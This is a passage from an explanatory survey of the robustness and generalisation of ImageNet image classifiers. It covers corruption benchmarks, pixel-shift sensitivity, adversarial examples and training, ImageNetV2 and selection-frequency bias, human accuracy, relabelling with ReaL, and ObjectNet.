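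The exact figure of 105 deserves less weight than the general finding. When a mild corruption adds little to AlexNet's error, the formula divides by a small number, which inflates the result. ResNet-50's worst scores are for elastic distortion (146) and JPEG compression (132), two of the three corruption types that raised AlexNet's error least. ResNet-50 lost clearly less accuracy than AlexNet on fog, brightness and contrast. AlexNet also started with lower accuracy, so it had less to lose.

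The standstill also ended soon after ResNet-50. DenseNet-121 made more errors than ResNet-50 on ordinary images but fewer on corrupted ones, and the larger ResNeXt lowered the relative mCE to 80. Even among the older networks, standard accuracy did not fully predict performance on corrupted images. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 differ by at most a point in accuracy on unaltered images, but by almost 9 points in mCE.

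### The four networks on corrupted images

Hendrycks and Dietterich did not report scores for VGG-16, Inception-v3 or NASNet. Taori and colleagues later tested all four networks on a larger collection of 38 corruption settings. It includes most of the ImageNet-C corruption types twice, once from the published files and once recomputed, because the published images also have some JPEG compression. The table gives average accuracy over all settings and severities.

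| Network | Standard accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 21.6% | 35.0 points |
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 31.3% | 40.3 points |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 41.6% | 34.5 points |
| Inception-v3 | 77.3% | 49.8% | 27.5 points |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.5% | 61.7% | 20.8 points |

AlexNet and ResNet-50 have almost the same gap between validation and corruption accuracy, which agrees with the relative mCE. But across the four networks of the running example, the gap halves from VGG-16 to NASNet. Corruption accuracy nearly doubles, rising by 30 points while validation accuracy rises by 11. The gap also shrinks at every step on the log-odds scale. Accuracy on corrupted images therefore meets the first two meanings of "moving together" with validation accuracy. These results do not show whether corruption scores predict anything about unaltered photographs.

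Standard accuracy alone can't explain the differences in accuracy on corrupted images. Inception-v3 beats ResNet-50 by 1.2 points on the validation set and by 8.2 on corrupted images. GoogLeNet, the first Inception network, is 1.8 points less accurate than VGG-16 on ordinary images but 7.5 points more accurate on corrupted ones. The VGG networks do worse on corrupted images than their standard accuracy would suggest, so progress looks larger when measured from VGG-16 than from AlexNet.

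The two best networks also take larger input images, 299 and 331 pixels wide instead of 224, which could help by itself. A blur that smears each pixel over a fixed number of neighbours destroys less detail in a larger image, because the object covers more pixels. Noise that varies from pixel to pixel also averages out better. Neither advantage exists if the tester scales the corruption up with the image.

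Some of the improvement has causes other than larger input images. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 both take 224-pixel images, yet ResNet-50 is 10.3 points more accurate on corrupted images. DenseNet-161 also takes 224-pixel images, and it scores 77.1% on the validation set and 49.4% on corrupted images, nearly the same on both as Inception-v3, which takes larger images.

NASNet's 12-point lead over Inception-v3 is harder to explain, because NASNet has a different cell design, has almost four times the parameters and takes larger images. A bigger network helps even at a fixed image size. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, DenseNet-161 had an mCE of 66.4, compared with 73.4 for the smaller DenseNet-121. Image size probably accounts for some of NASNet's lead, but we can't tell how much from these scores. Measuring its effect properly would require running one design at several image sizes, with the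 corruptions scaled to match.

ImageNet-C also covers only some of the ways an image can be damaged. *Can Exposure, Noise and Compression affect Image Recognition?* and a related article by Steffens, Messias and colleagues (2021), *On Robustness of Robotic and Autonomous Systems Perception*, focus on problems common in robot vision, such as badly exposed pictures and sensors with a narrow brightness range.

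### Shifting a picture by one pixel

Some changes too small for a person to notice still alter a network's answer. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) made two versions of each of 1,000 random validation images, differing by a one-pixel shift or a one-pixel change in size, and counted how often the top guess changed.

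The "crop" test used a random square cut from the photograph and resized to 224×224 pixels, then repeated this with the square moved one pixel diagonally. The "black" test used the whole photograph, shrunk to about 100 pixels and placed on a black background, then moved it by one pixel. The tests used public copies of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and InceptionResNetV2 (a later Inception network with residual shortcuts) from the Keras software library, and copies of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 from PyTorch. In the worst cases, the top guess changed about 30% of the time.

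| Share of images whose top guess changed | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Crop test, Keras copy | 5% | 14% |
| Crop test, PyTorch copy | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Black background, Keras copy | 11% | 29% |
| Black background, PyTorch copy | 18% | 20% |

The more accurate network appears nearly three times as fragile in the Keras copies, but there is almost no difference in the PyTorch copies. Both libraries use the same architectures, so the contrast must come from another difference between the copies, such as their training or how the software prepares images. The Keras figures alone therefore don't show that progress on ImageNet made networks less stable.

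Hendrycks and Dietterich's second benchmark, ImageNet-P, supports the more cautious reading. It consists of short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame, for example by sliding one pixel at a time. The score is the **flip probability**, the share of neighbouring frame pairs on which the network's top prediction differs. On the sliding sequences, it is about 11% for AlexNet, 4.5% for VGG-19 and 4.8% for ResNet-50. Averaged over ten kinds of change and scaled so that AlexNet scores 100, it is 66.9 for VGG-19 and 58.0 for ResNet-50. Both newer networks are much steadier than AlexNet, but ResNet-50 is not consistently steadier than VGG-19.

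Azulay and Weiss trace the sensitivity to one-pixel shifts to **subsampling**, the steps where a network keeps only every second value. Without subsampling, a shifted picture should produce a shifted grid of values, because a convolution applies the same filter everywhere, and averaging over the grid should remove the shift. Suppose a filter responds to a dog's nose at a single position, giving 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. Keeping the first, third, fifth and seventh values leaves only zeros. If the dog moves one pixel to the left, the response becomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, and the 1 is kept. By their count, InceptionResNetV2 subsamples by a total factor of 60, so they expect exact stability for only one in 60², or 3,600, possible shifts.

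The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur before subsampling. In their example, blurring turns the two responses into 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 and 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0. Subsampling then gives 0, 4, 4, 0 and 1, 6, 1, 0, which both add up to 8. But networks also apply nonlinear steps such as ReLU. If the next step sets everything below 5 to zero, the sums become 0 and 6, and the network is again sensitive to the shift. In their tests, networks with added blur did only somewhat better, and on the black background a one-pixel shift still changed the answer about 15% of the time.

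Training on randomly placed crops should teach a network to ignore shifts, and it does for familiar kinds of pictures. Azulay and Weiss rated how typical each image was by comparing ResNet-50's internal values for it with those for its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. For the most typical images, the top guess almost never changed. For the least typical, the probability of a change approached 30%, even in the crop test. Photographers favour certain views, so nearly all of ImageNet's Tibetan terriers appear in close-up with the face in the middle. The network's stability doesn't extend to a terrier at a distance among other objects, which is rare in ImageNet although it is an ordinary sight.

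### Texture and shape

The 2016 study of image quality had already suggested that blur does so much damage because it removes fine texture, which the networks may rely on to identify objects. A network that has learned to identify cats by their fur may not be able to recognise one from its outline alone, as a person can.

Robert Geirhos and colleagues pursued this idea in two papers that Hendrycks and Dietterich discuss. In the first, from 2017, they compared people with networks on noisy and distorted pictures and found that the two made different kinds of mistakes. Training a network on particular corruptions did not help it with others. In the second, from 2019, they argued that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture. To weaken the bias, they used style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the manner of another picture. This replaces a cat's fur with, say, brushstrokes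 but keeps the cat's outline, so texture is no longer a reliable clue to the label.

Taori and colleagues tested several ResNet-50 networks trained this way. The architecture is the same in every row, so only training can explain the differences.

| Training images for ResNet-50 | Standard accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 41.6% |
| Repainted only | 60.2% | 39.4% |
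| Ordinary and repainted | 74.6% | 47.9% |
| Ordinary and repainted, then more training on ordinary | 76.7% | 44.0% |

Mixed training raised accuracy on corrupted images by 6.3 points and lowered it on the validation set by 1.5. Further training on ordinary images restored standard accuracy but lowered accuracy on corrupted ones by almost 4 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich also found a clear benefit from mixed training, which reduced the mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7 to 69.3.

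These results fit the texture explanation but don't prove it. Repainting also adds variety to the training images, and later methods that added variety without targeting texture raised corruption accuracy too. The gap also doesn't measure overall accuracy. The network trained only on repainted images (second row) has the same 20.8-point gap as NASNet but is about 22 points less accurate on both tests.

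### Adversarial examples

Unlike corruptions, which are chosen without regard to the network, adversarial attacks are tailored to one particular network. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used such attacks in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* and came to a much less favourable conclusion about progress on ImageNet. They attacked 18 networks, including VGG-16, Inception-v3, NASNet and a revised ResNet-50, on 1,000 validation images, excluding those that the network already misclassified.

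Their question was how small a change could be and still fool the network. They measured size in two ways. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. One of their attacks, named C&W after its inventors, Carlini and Wagner, looks for an altered image x that minimises

λ·f(x, t) + ‖x − x₀‖²

where x₀ is the original image and t is the wrong class that the attacker wants. In the basic version, f is the amount by which the best other class outscores t, or zero once t has won. The second term keeps the change small, and the attack searches for the value of λ that gives the smallest successful change.

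Across the 18 networks, the size of the change needed to fool a network rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of its error rate, so smaller changes could fool the more accurate networks. Su and colleagues conclude that designers had sacrificed robustness for accuracy. *On the uncertainty principle of neural networks* (2022) later cites the result to support a general law that accuracy and robustness conflict.

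However, not all 18 networks fit such a law. MobileNet-0.50-160, a small network for phones, had a standard accuracy of only 59.1% but was among the easiest to fool, so low accuracy evidently doesn't guarantee robustness. Su and colleagues themselves describe a frontier, the best robustness that any of the networks achieved at a given accuracy. They also found that networks in the same family are similarly robust, which suggests that design matters more than size.

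Taori and colleagues' figures seem to suggest the opposite. They ran four attacks on each network, each with a fixed limit on how much the image could change. Two limits were ℓ∞ distances of 0.5/255 and 2/255, where 1/255 is one step of brightness in an ordinary image file, and the other two were ℓ2 distances of 0.1 and 0.5. The table shows average accuracy over the four attacks.

| Network | Standard accuracy | Average accuracy under small attacks | Second as a share of the first |
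|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 24.1% | 43% |
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 20.1% | 28% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 21.2% | 28% |
| Inception-v3 | 77.3% | 25.7% | 33% |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.5% | 37.0% | 45% |

Accuracy under attack rises with standard accuracy from VGG-16 to NASNet. This differs from Su and colleagues' finding partly because they attacked only images that the network had classified correctly, whereas Taori and colleagues' figure also rises with accuracy before the attack. The last column roughly corrects for this, and by that measure AlexNet is more robust than the three networks that followed it. NASNet is still slightly ahead.

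The two papers also measure different things, so they can rank the same networks differently and both be correct. Suppose half of network A's images need a change of size 1 to fool it and the other half need 9, while every image needs a change of 4 to fool network B. The average is 5 for A and 4 for B, so A looks more robust. But if changes are limited to size 2, A gets half the images wrong and B gets none wrong.

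Image size affects the ℓ2 results too. Changing every pixel value by the same amount δ gives an ℓ2 distance of δ√N for an image with N values. Su and colleagues divide the distance by the number of pixels, so the same change per pixel gives a larger image a smaller score. NASNet's images have 2.2 times as many pixels as VGG-16's, and its score would be about a third lower for this reason alone. Taori and colleagues' fixed ℓ2 limits have the opposite bias, because the attacker has to spread the same total over more pixels. Image size can't fully explain Su and colleagues' ℓ2 trend, since they found the same trend with ℓ∞, which doesn't depend on the number of pixels in this way.

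An average over four attacks does not measure worst-case accuracy, as Taori and colleagues point out. A network with 70% accuracy against the two weaker attacks and 4% against the two stronger ones would also average 37%, and a real attacker would use whichever attack works best. NASNet's score shows that it withstands some very small changes more often than VGG-16 does, but not that it is secure.

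### What adversarial training costs

In adversarial training, a network learns to correctly classify images altered by attacks that are generated during training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calculated how much accuracy on unaltered images networks lose as a result. The comparison covers 30 adversarially trained ImageNet networks from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests each network with four strong attacks limited to an ℓ∞ distance of 4/255. On average, the networks classify 73.1% of unaltered images correctly and 46.7% under attack.

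The adversarially trained networks have standard accuracy 8.5 points lower on average than ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture, with differences ranging from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4. Bunzel also reports a gap of 17.9 points to the best ordinary network, but that gap partly reflects differences in architecture and training data. The 8.5-point average drop also depends on the choice of baseline. For architectures in PyTorch's model collection, Bunzel used the original weights, and using the newer, more accurate weights from improved training recipes would make the drop look larger.

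This is better evidence for a trade-off than the comparison of 18 ordinary networks, because the architecture stays fixed. But it concerns a deliberate choice in training and doesn't show that every gain in standard accuracy makes a network easier to attack.

Resistance to attacks doesn't necessarily help with other altered images. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 in Taori and colleagues' collection reached about 60% accuracy under the four small attacks, compared with 21% for the ordinary version. But the ordinary version was more accurate on standard images (76.1% versus 62.4%) and on corrupted images (41.6% versus 32.4%).

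## A second ImageNet test set, 2018–2020

Corrupted images and adversarial examples start from the validation photographs, so they can't show whether the gains on those photographs were real. By 2018, researchers had been comparing networks on the same 50,000 images for years. Scores on a fixed set of images can rise without networks getting better at recognising objects, even if no network trains on those images, because researchers keep only the designs that score well on them.

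Suppose a team trains 100 variants of a network, all with a true accuracy of 76%. On 50,000 images, chance alone would spread their scores with a standard deviation of about 0.19 points. If the chance errors were independent, the best of the 100 would score about half a point above its true accuracy. Similar networks mostly fail on the same images, so the real effect should be smaller. But if the team publishes that variant and the next team starts from it, these chance gains may accumulate over many rounds. This is called adaptive overfitting, or test-set overfitting. If it were severe, much of the measured improvement from VGG-16 to NASNet could be false.

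### Three possible causes of a drop

Recht and colleagues tested this by running existing networks on the new photographs of ImageNetV2. A lower score there could have several causes. Let S be the old test set and S′ the new one, let D and D′ be the imagined sources of pictures behind them, and let A be a network's accuracy. Then

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

The **adaptivity gap**, A(S) − A(D), is the part of the old score that comes from tuning to those particular images. The **distribution gap**, A(D) − A(D′), arises if the new collection differs systematically from the old one, for example because its photographs are less clear. The **sampling gap**, A(D′) − A(S′), is the luck of the draw in the new set. (The paper calls it the "generalization gap".)

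Chance can be ruled out as the main cause. With 10,000 new images, the 95% confidence interval extends at most about 1 percentage point either way, and the 99.99% interval extends about 2 points.

Comparing many networks helps separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap, which can't be done with a single network. Newer networks come from more rounds of tuning on the validation set. If that tuning had inflated their scores, the newest and most accurate networks should lose the most accuracy on new photographs.

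### Collecting the new photographs

Recht and colleagues put most of their effort into keeping the distribution gap small. They took candidates from Flickr, the source of nearly all the validation images. They mostly used photographs from the year after July 2012, just after the benchmark's final release, because ImageNet might already have used up the good pictures from its own collection period, and near-copies of its photographs would have been hard to spot. They also sorted the search results by upload date, because Flickr's "relevance" ranking might rely on a network trained on ImageNet, which would have favoured pictures that such networks recognise.

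This gave 208,145 candidates. At least ten Mechanical Turk workers looked at each one, and its **selection frequency** is the share of them who said it showed the class. The grids also contained some of the original validation images, so the same workers rated old and new images together. This mattered because nobody could reassemble the workers of 2010 to 2012 or recover the exact voting thresholds.

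The main version of ImageNetV2, called MatchedFrequency, matches the selection frequencies of the old images within each class. The team sorted each class's validation images into five bins by selection frequency, from 0–0.2 up to 0.8–1. If 30% of them fell into one bin, three of the ten new images for that class came from the same bin. Matching per class matters because some classes are much clearer than others. Workers nearly always agreed on African elephants, but many confused the class "nail", the metal fastener, with fingernails.

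The researchers then reviewed every image themselves over 33 rounds, replacing wrong ones and near-duplicates. In one round, about half of the "great white sharks" were museum models or statues, far more than in the old set, so they replaced some of those too. The review raised accuracy by about 4 points, so it can't be why networks did worse on the new set.

### Results for the four networks

All 67 classifiers in the study did worse on the new photographs. For the convolutional networks, the drop was between about 10 and 14 points. A straight line summarises their scores well:

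new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

with both accuracies in percent. The table compares this formula with the actual results.

| Network | Validation set | ImageNetV2 | Gap | Formula | Difference from formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 58.8% | 12.8 points | 59.3% | −0.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 63.3% | 12.8 points | 64.3% | −1.0 |
| Inception-v3 | 77.3% | 65.7% | 11.6 points | 65.6% | +0.1 |
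| NASNet-A Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 points | 71.4% | +0.8 |

The formula predicts every result to within a point, about as close as the sampling error allows. From VGG-16 to NASNet, accuracy rose 10.9 points on the old set (from 71.6% to 82.5%) and 13.4 points on the new one (from 58.8% to 72.2%). The gap between the two sets shrank by 2.5 points, from 12.8 to 10.3.

The order of the networks hardly changed either. NASNet moved from fourth to first among the 67, and the other three moved by one or two places. Choosing a network by its validation score would also have worked well for the new photographs.

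The drop is still large. NASNet's accuracy on the new photographs is barely higher than VGG-16's on the old ones, so the drop is about equal to the gain from three years of progress in architecture.

### What the slope can and can't rule out

The slope of 1.11 means that each point gained on the validation set came with about 1.11 points on the new set. Overfitting would lower the slope. If half of every gain had come from tuning to the old images, and the new set were otherwise equivalent, the slope would be about 0.5. If the entire gain had come from tuning, the slope would be zero. The 95% confidence interval for the slope is 1.07 to 1.19, so the results show no such overfitting.

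Recht and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 new images. Overfitting seemed more likely there because the images are tiny and experiments take little compute. The slope was even steeper, at 1.69.

They suggest two reasons why so much reuse did so little harm. The first is that researchers may unintentionally follow a rule similar to the Ladder, an algorithm that Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt devised to protect machine learning competitions by limiting the feedback competitors get from the test set. The second is that the networks people try are fairly alike, since they all learn from the same images by similar methods. There may not be enough variety among them for anyone to find one that suits the 50,000 validation images by luck. The study offers little evidence for choosing between these explanations.

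A slope above 1 doesn't rule out every form of overfitting. If tuning had raised every network's score on the original test set by the same amount, say 3 points, every network would lose those 3 points on new images and the slope would stay the same. The new images were also harder, which affects the slope by itself. Harder images might have produced a slope of 1.2, which a little overfitting then lowered to 1.1. The plot would look the same if harder images alone had produced the slope of 1.1.

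Another experiment is evidence against a large constant bonus. The researchers chose five groups of 50,000 training images and, for each, trained a new ResNet-50 with the validation set in place of that group. Top-5 accuracy on the groups left out was between 92.55% and 92.62%, compared with 92.5% for the usual network on the validation set and 84.7% on ImageNetV2. If tuning ResNet-50's design on the validation images had raised its accuracy on them by several points, the new networks should have done worse on the groups left out. But designers also tune their networks to learn the training images well, so those groups had some influence on the design too.

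### Easier and harder photographs

The distribution gap was now the main suspected cause, so Recht and colleagues built two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs. Threshold0.7 has ten images per class with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and TopImages has the ten with the highest selection frequency.

| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
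|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets come from the same website and went through the same manual review, yet average accuracy differs by almost 14 points between them. That is about the same as the range among the convolutional networks after AlexNet. A network's score on new Flickr photographs therefore depends as much on how people pick the photographs as on which network is tested. The straight line appeared on all three sets, so the selection method changed the level of the scores much more than it changed the order of the networks.

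The original validation images, however, had an average selection frequency of 0.71, lower than that of any new set. If selection frequency measured how easy an image is, MatchedFrequency should have been slightly easier than the validation set, but it was almost 12 points harder.

### Deriving the straight line

In the skill-and-difficulty model, a network with skill s correctly classifies an image of difficulty τ with probability Φ(s − τ). This model could explain why such different test sets would all give straight lines.

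To find the network's accuracy on the whole set, let Z be a random number from the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. By definition, Φ(s − τ) is the probability that Z ≤ s − τ, which is the same as Z + τ ≤ s. For a random image, τ also follows a bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ², and the sum of two independent bell-curve numbers follows a bell curve too. The means and the variances add up, so Z + τ has mean μ and variance σ² + 1. The probability that it is at most s, which is the accuracy, is

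A = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

Let a be the accuracy on the probit scale, so that Φ(a) = A. On the old set, with mean μ₁ and variance σ₁², a₁ = (s − μ₁)/√(σ₁² + 1), so the skill must be s = μ₁ + a₁√(σ₁² + 1). Putting this into the same formula for the new set gives

a₂ = u·a₁ + v, with u = √(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1)

The numbers u and v depend only on the two test sets, not on a network's skill, so every network lies on the same line. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, u is 1 and v is negative, and every network's accuracy falls by the same amount on the probit scale.

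This is very nearly what happened to the four networks. On the probit scale, VGG-16 drops by 0.35, from 0.57 to 0.22, and ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and NASNet drop by 0.37, 0.34 and 0.35. A test set that is uniformly harder by about 0.35 would therefore account for all four scores, including NASNet's smaller gap. The log-odds scale gives similar results, so the smaller gap is not evidence that NASNet has greater effective robustness.

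The model is limited because it gives each image a single difficulty, the same for every network, and doesn't explain what makes an image difficult.

### Luck in the selection frequencies

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to how selection frequencies were matched. With about ten workers per image, the measured frequency is only an estimate of the true one, the share of all possible workers who would select the image. The errors go up as often as down, but they don't cancel out, because the researchers who built the new test set used the estimates to choose its images.

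As an analogy, suppose every coin in pile A always lands heads, while the coins in pile B are fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and keeps the coins from pile B that landed heads every time, about one in a thousand. Their records are identical to those of the coins in pile A, so only new flips can show that they still land heads just half the time.

The Flickr pool is like pile B because it contains many unclear photographs. If 60% of all workers would select a photograph, then eight or more out of ten workers will select it about one time in six, and it will pass for a clear one. Validation images had already survived an earlier vote, so their high scores are less often due to chance. When a Flickr image and a validation image have the same measured frequency, the Flickr image therefore tends to have a lower true frequency.

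In a simplified version, Engstrom and colleagues assume that the true frequencies in the Flickr pool follow a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. The frequencies of the validation images follow a beta distribution with parameters α + 1 and β. With n workers per image, a share n/(n + α + β) of the matched set then has the validation set's frequency distribution, as intended, and the rest has that of the unfiltered pool. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 10/14 or 71% of the images match the validation set in this way, and the other 29% are equivalent to random draws from the Flickr pool. Forty workers would raise the matching share to 91%, but no finite number would raise it to 100%.

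To check the real test set, the team showed both sets of images to 40 new workers per image, mixed in the same grids. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the validation images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. The new photographs were therefore less clear than the old ones, although the first measurement had put them slightly ahead (73% against 71%). Both frequencies are higher than before, probably because the team paid more and admitted only workers with good records, but that should affect both sets alike. The original data show the same bias, since matching with five workers per image instead of ten widened the accuracy gap from 12 points to 14.

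The next step was to estimate how the networks would have done if the true frequencies had matched. Giving more weight to the clearer ImageNetV2 images, based on the new 40-worker measurements, reduced the average gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Those measurements are also noisy, so this correction is too small. A statistical model that allows for the remaining noise estimates the gap at 3.6 ± 1.5 points. By this estimate, about 8 of the original 11.7 points come from selecting less clear photographs.

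*Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* still described the drop as unexplained in a 2024 review of ImageNet replicates, which seems too strong given these results. Only the last 3.6 points remain unexplained. Some of that could be overfitting, including the constant kind that the slope can't detect, but overfitting probably doesn't account for much more than 3.6 points of the drop. The remainder could also come from differences that the correction doesn't cover. For example, some workers click more readily than others, and the validation images have in effect passed two rounds of voting, years apart, while the new ones have passed only one.

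The correction also weakens the argument from the slope. The corrected slope is 1.01 ± 0.09, so newer networks no longer clearly gain more on the new images than on the old. They still gain about as much, which shows that the progress from VGG-16 to NASNet wasn't mostly an artefact of tuning.

### How people do on both sets

If the new photographs are less clear, people might do worse on them too. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested five people on both sets, after accounting for the many images that have several valid labels.

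Three of the five labellers reviewed every top prediction that 72 networks had made on 40,683 images, 182,597 distinct predictions in all, and marked each as right or wrong. Under this multi-label scoring, a prediction is correct if it names anything in the picture. All five then practised on other validation images, paying particular attention to dogs, insects and monkeys, and wrote a guide to the classes that are easy to confuse. In the test, they labelled 1,000 validation images and 1,000 from ImageNetV2 in random order, without knowing which set each image came from. They could look at 100 training images for each class, and took a median of 26 seconds per image.

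The table includes ResNet-50 and two of the best networks of the time. AdvProp was trained partly on adversarial examples, and FixRes was trained on about a billion Instagram pictures before ImageNet. "Objects" are the 590 classes that aren't living things.

| | All classes, validation | All classes, ImageNetV2 | Objects, validation | Objects, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |
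| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 92.3% | 86.7% |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |

Every network in the study still lost about 5 to 8 points, so missing labels don't explain the drop. The five people's scores changed by less than a point. Part of that could be a ceiling effect, since few images are hard for someone who scores 97%. But person A was less accurate than AdvProp and FixRes on the validation images and lost only 0.8 points, while those networks lost more than 5.

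The sample was only five people, all of whom co-wrote the paper. Persons A, B and C had seen the test images during the review, although they then stayed away from them for six months. D and E had not seen them and did just as well. With 1,000 images per set, each person's score is uncertain by 1 to 2 points, so the test could have missed a real drop of a point or two, but not one as large as ResNet-50's.

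Casual workers selected the new photographs slightly less often, and this difference is associated with most of the networks' losses. But people who knew the classes and took their time had no trouble with the same photographs. So although the difference in selection frequency explains which images are harder for networks, the networks' errors on them still show a weakness. The people's mistakes were mostly on animals. Of the ten images that all five people misclassified, nine showed dogs and one showed a monkey, whereas 19 of the 27 images that all 72 networks misclassified showed objects.

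### Gains that depend on the labels

A new test set built by the old procedure can't expose flaws in how that procedure labels images, because it repeats them. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) kept the old photographs and reassessed their labels. Six networks proposed labels for each validation image. If all six agreed with the original label, it stayed. For the remaining 24,889 images, five people judged each proposed label. The new label set, ReaL ("Reassessed Labels"), has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and leaves out the 3,163 images for which no label survived. A network's first guess counts as correct if it matches any accepted label.

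| Network | Original labels | ReaL | Reduction in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 79.0% | 26% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 82.9% | 29% |
| Inception-v3 | 77.2% | 83.6% | 28% |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.6% | 87.6% | 29% |
| Noisy Student (2019) | 88.4% | 90.6% | 19% |

From VGG-16 to NASNet, accuracy rose by 11.0 points on the original labels and by 8.6 on ReaL. The last column suggests that the whole gain on the original labels was genuine. ReaL lowers the error rate of all four networks by a similar proportion, a little over a quarter, and VGG-16 had more errors to begin with, so its accuracy rises by more points. In relative terms, NASNet has 39% fewer errors than VGG-16 on the original labels and 41% fewer on ReaL.

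The later gains carried over less fully to ReaL. From NASNet to Noisy Student, which also learned from a huge collection of extra images, the error rate fell by 33% on the original labels but by 24% on ReaL. Beyer and colleagues divided their networks into a less accurate and a more accurate half. Each point of accuracy gained on the original labels came with 0.86 points on ReaL in the less accurate half, but only 0.51 in the more accurate half. The original labels score 90.0% on ReaL, and the best networks scored higher.

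They attribute much of this to networks learning which of several valid labels ImageNet tends to use. Photos of desktop computers usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so a network that recognised everything and picked one valid label at random would match the original label for only about 30% of them. VGG-16 matches it for 60% and Noisy Student for 71%. For cucumbers, which often appear next to zucchini, random choice would match 74%, while VGG-16 matches 71% and Noisy Student 93%. ImageNetV2 would probably not reveal this effect, since a network that has learned these labelling patterns should benefit on both test sets.

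Six networks, including VGG-16 and Inception-v3, proposed labels for ReaL, and Guo notes that ReaL can miss errors if none of them proposed the right answer. Checking images one at a time also misses some errors. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* describes groups of duplicate photographs in which every copy has a different label, so no network that gives the same answer each time can get them all right.

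For the strongest networks, label quality eventually matters more than most differences in design. *When does dough become a bagel?* reviewed the remaining mistakes of networks that already score about 97% under multi-label scoring, and found that nearly half were not mistakes, though about 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers. The 2026 relabelling by Volkov and colleagues raised accuracy by at most 1.2% for networks trained on labelled images in the usual way, but by 5 to 6% for multimodal language models, chatbot-style systems that also take pictures as input. ReaL raised the four networks' scores by far more than 1.2%, so scores from the two relabellings aren't interchangeable. But the larger rise for multimodal models fits the idea that networks trained on ImageNet learn its labelling habits, since a model that never learned those habits gains more when they are corrected.

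## Hard photographs, renditions and strange poses, from 2019

Recht and colleagues designed ImageNetV2 to resemble the original photographs, so it can't measure how well networks classify pictures that people rarely take or upload. From 2019, several teams built test sets of such pictures. Some took their own photographs of objects in odd positions, others kept only photographs that a network had misclassified, and others used drawings and sculptures instead of photographs.

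### ObjectNet: household objects in random positions

Most pictures on Flickr show objects upright and in their usual places, and a network can learn to rely on these patterns. For example, a kitchen counter in the background makes "teapot" a better guess than "drill", even if the network hasn't detected a teapot's shape. In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) borrowed a method from experimental science and randomly varied the background, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint, so that none of the three could serve as a clue.

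Paid Mechanical Turk workers photographed things in their own homes. Each worker picked an object from a list of ten. The list had no example pictures, because these might have influenced which chair or teapot the worker chose. The worker's phone then showed an animated box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, turning into the required position. The worker took the object to a kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom, lined it up with the box on the screen, and photographed it from above, from the side or at 45 degrees. With 50 possible rotations, there were 600 combinations of room, viewpoint and rotation. Workers could match a rotation to within about 20 degrees.

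The 5,982 workers submitted 95,824 photographs, and the team kept 50,000 after checking each one. Almost a quarter of the submissions were photographs of a screen, from workers who didn't have the object. The team removed these because networks classify them very easily. The finished set covers 313 kinds of household object, 113 of which match ImageNet classes. It has no training set, and its licence forbids using its images to adjust a network. In some ways the photographs are easier than ImageNet's, since the object is usually near the centre and mostly unobstructed. The set also has no animals, so it lacks the dog breeds that make up 12% of ImageNet's classes.

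Barbu and colleagues tested six networks on the 113 shared classes: AlexNet, VGG-19, ResNet-152, Inception-v4, NASNet-A and PNASNet-5, which also came from an automatic search. NASNet-A is part of the running example, and VGG-19, ResNet-152 and Inception-v4 are close relatives of the example's other three networks. All six scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. ResNet-152 got 29% of the ObjectNet photographs right. Networks that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet, but there was no sign that the gap between the two scores was closing.

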